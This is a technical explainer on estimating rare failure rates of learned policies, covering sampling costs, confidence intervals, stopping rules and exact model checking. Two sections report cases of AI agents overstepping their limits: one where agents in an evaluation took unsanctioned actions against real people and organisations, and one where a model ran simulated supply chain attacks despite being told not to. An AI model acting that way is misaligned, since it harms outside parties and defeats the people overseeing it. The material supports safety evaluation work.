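# Estimating Rare Failures of Learned Policies: Monte Carlo Sampling or Exact Enumeration

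## What is being estimated, and the two ways to get it

A learned policy is a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, such as a robot controller, a game-playing network or a language model. It can behave well in nearly every run and still, on rare occasions, do something its operators have forbidden. There are two basic ways to find out how often this happens. Naive Monte Carlo sampling means running the policy many times and reporting the fraction of runs that went wrong. Exact enumeration means accounting for every way a run can go and adding up the probabilities of the bad ones. Sampling is easy to set up, but it takes more runs as the failure gets rarer. The computation needed for enumeration depends mainly on the number of cases, and many systems have too many to go through.

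### Policies, episodes and violations

The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, and means a rule that maps an observation to an action. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introduction to the field, distinguishes deterministic policies, which always return the same action for the same observation, from stochastic ones, which assign each action a probability and pick one at random according to those probabilities. A language model is a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

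An episode is one complete run, from a starting state or prompt to the end. Three things can differ between episodes: the starting state or prompt, the environment's response (a gust of wind, another driver, the output of a software tool), and the policy's own choice of action. OpenAI writes the probability of an episode $\tau$ as a product with one kind of factor for each:

$$P(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

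Here $\rho_0(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the last factor is the probability that the environment then moves to state $s_{t+1}$.

Researchers often fix two of these sources and study the third. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) draws random prompts and always takes the model's top-ranked next token, so only the input is random. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prompt and studies the randomness in how the model samples its answer. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) simulates an aircraft landing in gusty wind, with all the randomness in the environment. Rates from these set-ups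 are not interchangeable. A model can have a failure rate of zero on one prompt and one in a thousand over a broad mix of prompts, so reports should state the distribution behind a failure rate.

A violation is the undesired event, defined precisely enough that every episode either contains it or does not. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The detector is the rule, classifier or judge that applies the definition to an episode. For the aircraft, it is a pair of inequalities on recorded positions. Violations in language are harder to define. Wu and Hilton suggest that one could define "the model writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and checking whether the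 reply ends in YES. This definition is formal, but the resulting estimate measures GPT-4's verdicts, so any mistakes in them affect it.

The violation rate, $p$, is the probability that one episode from the stated distribution contains a violation.

### From one episode to a deployment

A rate of one in a million sounds negligible until someone multiplies it by the number of episodes. Over $N$ independent episodes, the probability of at least one violation is

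$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.000001$, the chance of at least one violation in a batch of a million episodes is about 63%. The expected number of violations is one, but about 37% of batches contain none and about 26% contain two or more. At three million episodes, the chance of at least one reaches 95%.

The same formula explains why a test without violations is weak evidence of safe deployment. At this rate, a trial of 10,000 episodes has only a 1% chance of turning up a violation, while a deployment of ten million episodes will almost certainly produce some, with an average of about ten. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) motivate their work with this gap, noting that a model may give safe responses throughout a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information among billions of requests. Yang and colleagues make the same point about agents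 (models that execute code and operate other software), where a billion users could make a one-in-a-billion failure a regular event.

Given a tolerance for violations across the whole deployment, we can solve the formula for the largest acceptable $p$. If an operator will accept a 1% chance of any violation in a billion episodes, $p$ must be below about $10^{-11}$.

Multiplying $p$ by $N$ gives the correct expected number of violations even when episodes share prompts or conditions, but the 63% above requires independent episodes. Suppose one prompt in a million always triggers a violation and the others never do. With a million independently drawn prompts, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. If one randomly chosen prompt is instead repeated a million times, the chance is one in a million, but if that prompt does trigger a violation, it does so all million times. The expected number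 of violations is one in both cases.

### One sum, estimated or computed

The violation rate is a sum over all possible episodes:

$$p = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ contains a violation}]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the detector finds a violation and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total probability of the violating episodes. If the disturbances are continuous, as with wind, an integral replaces the sum. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) gives the language-model version for a fixed prompt. The probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of an event is the sum, over all completions, of that product times a 0/1 indicator.

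Naive sampling estimates $p$ by simulating $n$ independent episodes and averaging the indicator over them. Each episode $\tau$ occurs with probability $P(\tau)$, so this average equals $p$ in expectation. Enumeration computes the sum directly, term by term or in groups of terms.

If a deterministic policy has 1,000 equally likely inputs and 2 of them lead to a violation, checking all 1,000 gives $p = 2/1{,}000 = 0.002$ with no statistical error. A random sample of 100 inputs, with repeats allowed, has a $0.998^{100}$, or about 82%, chance of missing both bad inputs and giving an estimate of zero. It has about a 16% chance of containing exactly one violation, which gives an estimate of 0.01, five times too high. No sample of 100 can give 0.002, because the possible estimates are multiples of 0.01. The estimates would still average 0.002 over many repeated samples, but that doesn't make a single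 estimate reliable.

Even 1,000 random draws, which take as many policy runs as the full check, miss both bad inputs about 14% of the time. But sampling becomes the better method when the list is long enough. With a trillion inputs and the same share of bad ones, 1,000 draws are exactly as informative as before, while the full check takes a billion times as many policy runs.

Wu and Hilton put the practical boundary for sampling at roughly $1/n$. When $p$ is well above that, the sample average works. When $p$ is far below it, the average is almost always zero, whether the rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes naive sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, but whether that holds depends on the sampling budget. Wu and Hilton allowed each method $2^{16}$ model calls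 (about 65,000), but they got their reference values for rates in this same range by brute force, drawing $2^{32}$ samples (about 4.3 billion) from very small models. Even that many samples yields only about four expected hits at the bottom of the range, so the reference values there are rough.

In a few problems the sum reduces to a formula. In the slides for their study, Lipkis and Agogino include a toy runway example in which a normal-distribution formula gives the failure probability, about $4.023\times10^{-13}$. Naive sampling would need an average of about 2.5 trillion runs per failure. They also sampled from a distribution skewed towards failures and corrected for the skew. With 10 million such samples, they estimated the probability at $3.253\times10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.378\times10^{-13}$. This estimate is about 19% below the exact value. That relative error can be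 calculated only when the exact value is known, which is a reason to want exact answers on small problems even when the real system is too big for them.

### What can be enumerated, and what access it takes

Listing episodes one at a time is rarely the best way to compute the sum. The alternatives differ in what they enumerate and in what the tester must already have.

| Method | What it goes through | What the tester needs |
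|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | Randomly drawn episodes | A simulator or live system that runs |
| Enumeration of a finite list | Every input on the list | Each input's probability, and a way to run the policy on any chosen input |
| Enumeration of states | Every state the policy can enter | The environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities |
| Enumeration of regions | Pieces of a continuous input space | The policy's weights and the distribution of inputs |
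| Enumeration of outputs | Every possible continuation of a prompt | The model's probability for each next token |

All five also need a detector. The finite list, which is the 1,000-input case, works as described only if the policy and its environment are deterministic. Otherwise each input has its own violation probability, which somebody has to compute or estimate.

Enumerating states takes less computation than enumerating paths because many episodes pass through the same states. An environment with 100 states and 20 steps can have up to $10^{40}$ different paths. But if the detector only checks whether the system ever enters a forbidden state, the tester needs only 2,000 numbers, one for each state and time step, giving the probability that a violation follows from there. Fixing the policy turns the environment into a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only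 on the current one, and standard methods can compute these probabilities for such chains.

The same recursion applies to language models, but it doesn't reduce the computation. Yang and colleagues express the probability that a violation follows a given piece of text as the average of the probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by how likely the model is to produce that token. Two different beginnings never merge into one state, so the tree keeps branching. GPT-2 Small, an early model that is tiny by present standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs.

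Continuous inputs, such as sensor readings, cannot be listed one by one, so the tester divides the input space into regions and uses the network's weights to work out which regions lead to a forbidden action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes exact methods that return the unsafe set as a union of polytopes, flat-sided shapes whose volume the tester can then estimate. This analysis covers a single decision of the policy. Extending it to a whole episode requires knowing the transition dynamics, or at least approximating them conservatively.

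Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and they include networks with millions or billions of parameters. Even with every weight, a tester may only be able to run such a network and observe its outputs.

### Three questions that people mix up

"Is this policy safe?" can mean at least three things, and they take very different amounts of work.

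One question is whether a violation can happen at all. A single violating episode proves that it can, and Corso and colleagues call the search for one falsification. Sampling can never prove that violations are impossible, because the next episode might contain one. A proof has to cover every case. For neural networks, Marzari and colleagues note that this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Characterising all the violating inputs is #P-hard, the analogous label for problems that require counting solutions rather than finding one.

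Another question is whether $p$ lies below some limit. Regulators and operators often need to know only this. Enumeration can then stop early if the tester tracks the unresolved mass, the total probability of the cases not yet classified. The true $p$ is at least the total probability of the violations found so far, and at most that total plus the unresolved mass. Suppose the ten most common inputs on a list of 1,000 carry 99.9% of the probability, and none of them leads to a violation. Ten checks then prove that $p$ is at most 0.001. If all the inputs are equally likely, stopping early saves far fewer checks, because each check resolves only a thousandth of the total. Sampling can also support a limit, but only at a stated level of confidence, and a lower limit requires more episodes without a violation.

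The last is the value of $p$, say to within 10%. A single example or a loose bound isn't enough for that. Yang and colleagues observe that red teaming, the deliberate hunt for inputs that make a model fail, can succeed without establishing how frequent the failure is. Finding the most likely violation isn't enough either, because $p$ is the sum of the probabilities of all violations. A language model might have a million different violating outputs, each with a probability of $10^{-12}$. The most likely one would then have a probability of one in a trillion, while the violation rate would be one in a million. Lipkis and Agogino warn of a similar problem with continuous disturbances, where the figure given for a single failure is a probability density, which doesn't account for the nearly identical failures around it and which a reader can easily mistake for a sign of exceptionally low risk.

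## How many samples a rare violation needs

The accuracy of a sampled estimate depends on how many violations the sample contains, so rarer violations require more episodes. If a good estimate needs a few hundred violations and one episode in a million contains one, the test requires a few hundred million episodes.

### Why the cost grows as 1/p

Let $X_i$ be 1 if episode $i$ contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Its mean is $p$. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the mean of $X_i^2$ is also $p$, and the variance of $X_i$ is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The estimate $\hat p$ is the average of $n$ independent copies, which divides the variance by $n$:

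$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Dividing it by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

When the sample contains many violations, $\hat p$ roughly follows a normal distribution and lands within $z$ standard errors of $p$ with a probability that depends only on $z$. For 95%, $z$ is 1.96. Setting $z$ times the relative standard error equal to the relative error $r$ that the tester will accept, and solving for $n$, gives

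$$n=\frac{z^2(1-p)}{r^2p}$$

For $r$ = 10%, $z^2/r^2$ is about 384, so estimating a small violation rate $p$ takes about $384/p$ episodes. The expected number of violations in $n$ episodes is $np$, so this means collecting about 384 violations, whatever the rate. Halving the error to 5% takes four times as many episodes.

For a fixed number of episodes, the relative error grows as violations get rarer, because the absolute error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt p$, more slowly than the probability $p$ being estimated.

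| Violation rate $p$ | Average episodes to the first violation | Clean episodes needed to claim a rate below $p$ (95% confidence) | Episodes for ±10% (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 38,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 384,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.84 million |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 38.4 million |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 3 million | 384 million |
| 0.0000001 | 10 million | 30 million | 3.84 billion |
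| 0.00000001 | 100 million | 300 million | 38.4 billion |
| 0.000000001 | 1 billion | 3 billion | 384 billion |

If an episode takes one second, a thousand simulators running in parallel need about four and a half days to complete the runs in the last column for a failure probability of one in a million, and about 12 years for one in a billion. Lipkis and Agogino's runway example has a failure probability of about $4\times10^{-13}$, so estimating it to within ±10% would take nearly a quadrillion runs.

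*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) derives the same $1/p$ growth for simulated tests of self-driving cars. It puts the human accident rate at around 1.5 per 100 million miles. If we treat each mile as an independent episode, measuring that rate to within 10% takes about 26 billion miles. The paper also points out that in many physical systems the probability of failure falls exponentially as the definition of failure gets more severe, so the number of runs needed grows exponentially. For example, if a robot fails when a normally distributed disturbance exceeds three standard deviations, the probability of failure is about 0.00135, and 284,000 episodes are enough for ±10%. If the robot is improved to tolerate twice the disturbance, so that it fails only above six standard deviations, the probability drops to about one in a billion, and the same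 accuracy takes 390 billion episodes, more than a million times as many.

### What a clean run supports

A run without violations can be enough to show that $p$ is below some limit. The probability of $n$ clean independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$, and requiring this to be at most 5% gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

After $n$ episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is about $4.6/n$. The 95% means that a policy with a rate exactly at the limit would pass this test 5% of the time, and a worse policy less often. The probability that a policy which has passed is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was beforehand.

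The rule also means that a policy has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. A policy whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing $3/p$ episodes without a violation. At a tenth of the limit the chance is 74%, and at a hundredth it is 97%. A tester who expects an occasional violation can decide in advance to allow one in $4.7/p$ episodes, or two in $6.3/p$, and make the same claim at the same confidence. Allowing one violation raises the chance of passing at half the limit from 22% to about 32%, but makes the test 58% longer.

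### Why Hoeffding's bound misleads here

The normal approximation behind $384/p$ is only approximate, and people who want a guarantee often turn to Hoeffding's inequality, which for outcomes of 0 or 1 also goes by the name of the Okamoto bound. An estimate will miss the truth by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $\delta$ if

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The formula doesn't contain $p$, so the number of episodes it requires doesn't grow as $1/p$. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that $\varepsilon = 0.01$ at 95% confidence takes 18,445 episodes, whatever the violation rate. But if the rate is one in a million, 18,445 episodes contain no violation about 98% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. An estimate of zero is within 0.01 of the true rate, as it would be if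 the rate were one in a billion, so this error bound is too wide to distinguish the two.

A useful estimate needs $\varepsilon$ well below $p$. With $\varepsilon = p/10$, Hoeffding's bound requires about $184/p^2$ episodes. For $p = 10^{-6}$ this is $1.8\times10^{14}$ episodes, about 480,000 times the $3.8\times10^{8}$ given by the variance formula. Most of the gap arises because Hoeffding's bound must hold for every $p$, including $p = 1/2$, where the variance of a single outcome is 1/4. At $p = 10^{-6}$ the variance is 250,000 times smaller, but the bound does not take this into account. The remaining factor of about two comes from not relying on the normal approximation.

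Whether the bound is a sensible choice therefore depends on the tolerance. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses it to set the number of simulated futures that an agent checks before acting. The agent's shield, a component that can override its actions, accepts a situation only if the estimated probability of staying safe exceeds the required level by at least $\varepsilon$. This is practical with a tolerance of several percent. With a tolerance of one in a million, $\varepsilon$ would have to be smaller still, and even a sample with no violations couldn't pass until it contained more than 1.8 trillion futures, compared with three million under the rule of three.

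Other inequalities restore the $1/p$ growth because they account for the small variance. The table gives the number of episodes each requires for ±10% at 95% confidence.

| Method | Formula for small $p$ | Episodes required | At $p = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | $z^2/(r^2p)$ | $384/p$ | 384 million |
| Bernstein's inequality | $2\ln(2/\delta)(1+r/3)/(r^2p)$ | $762/p$ | 762 million |
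| Chernoff's bound, relative form | $3\ln(2/\delta)/(r^2p)$ | $1{,}107/p$ | 1.1 billion |
| Chebyshev's inequality | $1/(\delta r^2p)$ | $2{,}000/p$ | 2 billion |
| Hoeffding's inequality | $\ln(2/\delta)/(2r^2p^2)$ | $184/p^2$ | 180 trillion |

Arief and colleagues give the Chebyshev condition, which uses only the variance and requires about five times as many samples as the normal approximation. Bernstein's inequality requires about twice as many as the normal approximation.

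Every formula in the table contains $p$, which is unknown. Using the largest possible variance is safe but doesn't help, since Bernstein's inequality then gives even wider intervals than Hoeffding's, as Budde and colleagues note. An upper limit on $p$ doesn't help with planning either, because the true rate could be lower and require more episodes. The tester needs a lower limit on $p$, or a rule for stopping based on the violations seen so far.

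### Intervals when there are few violations

Once the episodes have been run, the tester has $k$ violations in $n$ episodes and wants a range for $p$. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the stated coverage for every possible $p$:

$$\left[B\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\right),\ B\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\right)\right]$$

Here $B(q; a, b)$ is the $q$-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which any statistics package can compute. The lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more violations would have probability $\delta/2$, and the upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would. With no violations, the lower end is zero and the upper end is $1-(\delta/2)^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$ at 95% confidence. A tester who only wants an upper limit can put the whole 5% error probability on that side, which lowers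 the limit to about $3/n$, known as the rule of three.

These intervals are very wide when violations are few. One violation in a million episodes gives an interval from about $2.5\times10^{-8}$ to $5.6\times10^{-6}$, a factor of more than 200. Ten violations in ten million episodes give the same estimate, but the interval is narrower, from about half the estimate to nearly double it.

The textbook interval, which comes from the normal approximation, is

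$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If there are no violations, $\hat p$ and the square root are both zero, so the interval contains only zero. This implies certainty about $p$ when the sample contains the least information about it. If a test is long enough that the expected number of violations is one, 37% of such tests contain none, and the nominal 95% interval includes the true rate only about 63% of the time. If the expected number is 0.1, coverage falls below 10%.

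Budde and colleagues classify this interval as unsound, along with several refinements that reach the stated coverage only on average over all values of $p$. Such an average does not guarantee the stated coverage when $p$ is near zero, as it is for rare violations. They also surveyed statistical model checkers, which are programs that estimate the probability of events in a system by simulating it. Of the eight tools that work with a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method by default.

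Reporting a violation rate of "0%" after a test with no violations understates the true rate if violations are possible at all, and it omits the number of episodes tested. "No violations in 300 episodes, so below 1% at 95% confidence" lets the reader compare the result with a test of three million episodes.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes a recent case in its *Incident Report*. In a cyber evaluation in July 2026, seven models attempted the same kind of challenge with internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

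The estimate is 8.2%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. The textbook interval, from 3.3% to 13.1%, is too low at both ends. If none of the 122 runs had contained a violation, the 95% upper limit would still have been about 2.4%, or one run in 41.

The 8.2% is a pooled rate across seven models, not the violation rate of any one policy. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore had violations in nine of its 43 runs, or 21% (interval 10% to 36%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 2.9% (interval 0.07% to 15%). The other five models had 44 clean runs between them, fewer than nine each on average. Even nine clean runs are compatible with a violation rate as high as 28%, so the test is weak evidence that those models commit fewer violations.

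Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume independent runs. According to AISI, the actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left behind. One violation therefore made others more likely. Ten connected runs give less information than ten independent ones, and how much less depends on how strongly the runs were connected. The set-up also differed between runs. AISI used two versions of the test environment, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended scope. AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

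Correlation is more common in language-model tests than this unusual incident might suggest, because testers often sample many answers to each prompt. A standard correction for groups of $m$ episodes divides the number of episodes by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two episodes in the same group. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts and samples each one 1,000 times, a million episodes in all. If the prompt alone decides whether there is a violation, $\rho$ is 1 and the test is worth 1,000 episodes. A clean result then supports a limit of 0.3%, whereas the rule of three applied to a million episodes would give 0.0003%. With a correlation of only 0.01, the test is worth about 91,000 episodes, and further sampling from the same 1,000 prompts could never push that above 100,000. More prompts would.

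Treating correlated episodes as independent doesn't bias the estimated violation rate if the prompts come from the right distribution, but it makes the confidence interval too narrow. When a test finds no violations, the upper limit on the rate is therefore too low.

### Deciding when to stop

A tester who doesn't know $p$ can't calculate $384/p$ in advance. The simplest alternative is to run episodes until $k$ violations have occurred. The relative standard error is then about $1/\sqrt k$, so 100 violations give roughly ±20% at 95% confidence and 384 give ±10%. The test takes $k/p$ episodes on average, so it automatically runs longer for a rarer violation.

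Stopping at the $k$th violation biases the obvious estimate, $k$ divided by the number of episodes $N$. On average, it is too high by a factor of about $k/(k-1)$, which is negligible at 384 violations and about 11% too high at ten. If the true rate is one in a million, stopping at the first violation and reporting $1/N$ gives an estimate that averages about 14 times too high, because a few early violations produce very large estimates. With two or more violations, using $(k-1)/(N-1)$ instead removes the bias.

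In 2000, Paul Dagum, Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Sheldon Ross published a version of this idea with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the normal approximation. For outcomes of 0 or 1, their basic stopping rule continues until the number of violations reaches

$$\Upsilon=1+(1+r)\,\frac{4(e-2)\ln(2/\delta)}{r^2}$$

and then reports $\Upsilon/N$. For ±10% at 95% confidence, $\Upsilon$ is about 1,167, so the average cost is about $1{,}167/p$, three times that of the approximate rule. Their full algorithm uses this rule for a rough first estimate, then estimates the variance, and uses both to set the length of a final run. It can save a lot when outcomes are graded and vary little. For a rare yes-or-no violation there is little to save, because the variance is practically equal to $p$.

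If the policy never commits a violation, none of these rules ends the test, so the tester also needs a maximum number of episodes. A run that reaches this maximum without a violation gives only an upper limit on the violation probability.

Testing whether a violation rate is above a limit can take much less sampling. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares two rates on either side of the limit and keeps a running score of which fits the data better. For a limit of one in a million, the two rates might be 0.5 and 1.5 in a million. Each violation then adds $\ln(1.5/0.5)$, about 1.1, to the score, and each clean episode subtracts about a millionth. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, the test ends when the score reaches +2.94 (above the limit) or −2.94 (below it). A policy with no violations passes after about 2.9 million episodes. Each violation adds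 about 1.1 million episodes to that total, and the policy fails immediately if three occur within the first 350,000.

The test's average length depends on how far the true rate is from the limit. Wald's approximations, adjusted for the jump that each violation causes, give an average of about 3.3 million episodes if the true rate is a tenth of the limit, about 6 million at half the limit, about 9 million just below it and about a third of a million at ten times the limit. Between the two chosen rates, the test may give either answer more than 5% of the time. Budde and colleagues regard the test as sound if the user accepts this indifference region as the margin of error. Narrowing the region to 10% either side of the limit raises the worst-case average above 200 million episodes, which is close to the number needed to estimate $p$ to within 10%.

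A tester can't calculate an ordinary interval after every episode and stop as soon as it looks narrow enough. Budde and colleagues explain that the estimate and the width of the interval are generally correlated, so stopping on a narrow interval favours certain estimates. The problem is especially bad when violations are rare and the tester uses the textbook interval, which has zero width after the first clean episode, so the test would stop there. Even the Clopper–Pearson interval loses its guarantee under this procedure. Of the ten tools in their survey that choose their own number of runs, only two did so soundly.

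Restarting a test until it passes causes the same problem. Suppose a tester needs three million clean episodes to claim a rate below one in a million, but sees a violation, changes a detail of the set-up that doesn't affect the policy, and starts again. A policy exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The reported rate is too low when the tester stops at a reassuring result, whereas the $1/N$ estimate above is too high because sampling stops at a violation.

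The tester can look at the results repeatedly without losing the guarantee by dividing the permitted error among the looks. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) does this for successive batches of policies, giving each batch a fixed fraction of the error that remains. The same method works for repeated looks at one policy. With a total of 5% and a fraction of one half, the first look gets 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the third 0.625%. The total never exceeds 5%, however many looks there are. A clean run then needs $3.7/p$ episodes to support the claim at the first look and $5.1/p$ at the third, compared with $3/p$ for a single planned look.

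AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool for adaptive stopping in language-model evaluations. It continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. For a rare violation, stability alone is a poor reason to stop, because the estimate stays at zero until the first violation occurs.

### Comparing two policies

Developers often care less about the rate itself than about whether a new policy is safer than the old one. To detect a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each policy needs about

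$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

episodes. The numerator contains the combined variance of the two estimates, and the denominator is the square of the gap between them. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is there), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. If the new policy has half the violation rate of the old one, $p_2 = p_1/2$, the bracket is about $1.5p_1$ and the denominator is $p_1^2/4$. This gives about $47/p_1$ episodes for each policy. At one in a million that is 47 million each, enough to expect 47 violations from the old policy and about 24 from the new one. A smaller improvement costs far more: showing a 10% reduction takes about $1{,}500/p_1$ episodes each.

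Differences between common behaviours take far fewer runs to establish. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a later AISI evaluation, this one entirely in simulation. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. If the first two figures were the true rates, about 40 independent runs of each model would distinguish them with 80% power. The article doesn't give the number of runs, so the figure for GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret. Twenty runs without an attack would be consistent with a rate of up to 14%, higher than the one observed for GPT-5.6 Sol, while 300 would lower that limit to 1%.

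Comparing many policies requires more episodes per policy, because each comparison is another chance to be wrong. If a developer computes a separate 95% interval for each of 20 policies from independent runs, and each interval has exactly 95% coverage, there is a 64% chance that at least one misses its policy's true rate. D'Argenio and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of intervals, leaving 0.25% for each. To identify which of the 20 policies are below a limit $p$, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them, the developer needs about $6/p$ failure-free episodes for each policy cleared, twice what the rule of three requires for a single policy.

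## Computing the violation rate exactly in a finite environment

If a policy acts in an environment with finitely many states and known probabilities, a tester can compute $p$ without running any episodes. The tester first combines the policy and the environment into a Markov chain, then solves a set of equations for the probability that the chain reaches a violation. Probabilistic model checkers, such as the open-source programs PRISM and Storm, automate most of this process.

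### Building the induced Markov chain

The tester first writes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states, one or more starting states, the actions available in each state, and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Most definitions also include a reward for training, but Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that verification does not need it.

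The construction then goes as follows:

1. Put the starting states on a list.
2. Take a state off the list and query the policy once, for its action or for its probability of each action.
3. Use the MDP to find the states that can come next under those actions, and record the probability of each.
4. Add any successor that has not appeared before to the list, unless the episode ends there or contains a violation by then.
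5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

The result is the induced Markov chain. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool that builds this chain for neural networks by having Storm call the network in each reachable state, so states that the policy never enters require no computation. In one of the paper's environments, a taxi has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The MDP has 8,576 states, but the trained policy can reach only 252 of them.

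For a deterministic policy, the chain copies the transition probabilities of the chosen action. For a stochastic policy, the tester averages over the actions:

$$P(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives an example in which the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from state A to state B with probability 0.2, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

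COOL-MC originally handled stochastic policies by taking only the most probable action in each state. This is faster, but it gives the violation rate of a different policy. Gross and Spieker compared this shortcut with a calculation for the policy as trained on Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The collision probability was 0 with the shortcut and 1 for the trained policy. The shortcut is especially risky for rare violations, because they may come from actions that the policy seldom takes.

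Including every action can increase the number of states to enumerate. Networks usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a positive probability, so the policy can reach any state that some sequence of actions can reach. In all of Gross and Spieker's tests, the stochastic policy reached as many states as the whole environment contained.

A tester can drop very unlikely actions and count their probability as unresolved mass, but the total dropped has to be much smaller than the violation rate $p$. Dropping up to $10^{-6}$ of the probability at each of 100 steps can leave $10^{-4}$ unresolved, which is a hundred times a violation rate of one in a million. To compute that rate to within 10%, the tester can drop no more than about $10^{-9}$ per step.

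The state must also contain everything that affects what happens next. If the policy uses its last three observations, the state has to include them, and $n$ states can become $n^3$. If the detector reports a violation after three near misses, the state needs a counter, which can triple the number of states. A policy that takes the time as input needs a separate query for each combination of state and time, so 10,000 states over 100 steps require a million queries. A time limit that isn't an input to the policy doesn't require a copy of each state for every time step, because the calculation can track time separately.

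### Solving a small chain

Suppose a robot is either clear of obstacles or near one. The chain has these transition probabilities:

| From | To "clear" | To "near" | To "done" | To violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clear" | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "near" | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The 0.001 might come from a policy that brakes 99% of the time and drives on 1% of the time, if driving on hits the obstacle 10% of the time. Taking only the most probable action would then give a violation rate of zero.

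For an episode that ends at a fixed time $T$, let $x_t(s)$ be the probability of a violation by time $T$, given that the system is in state $s$ at time $t$. At the end, $x_T(s)$ is 1 for the violation state and 0 for every other state. Earlier values follow by working backwards:

$$x_t(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{t+1}(s')$$

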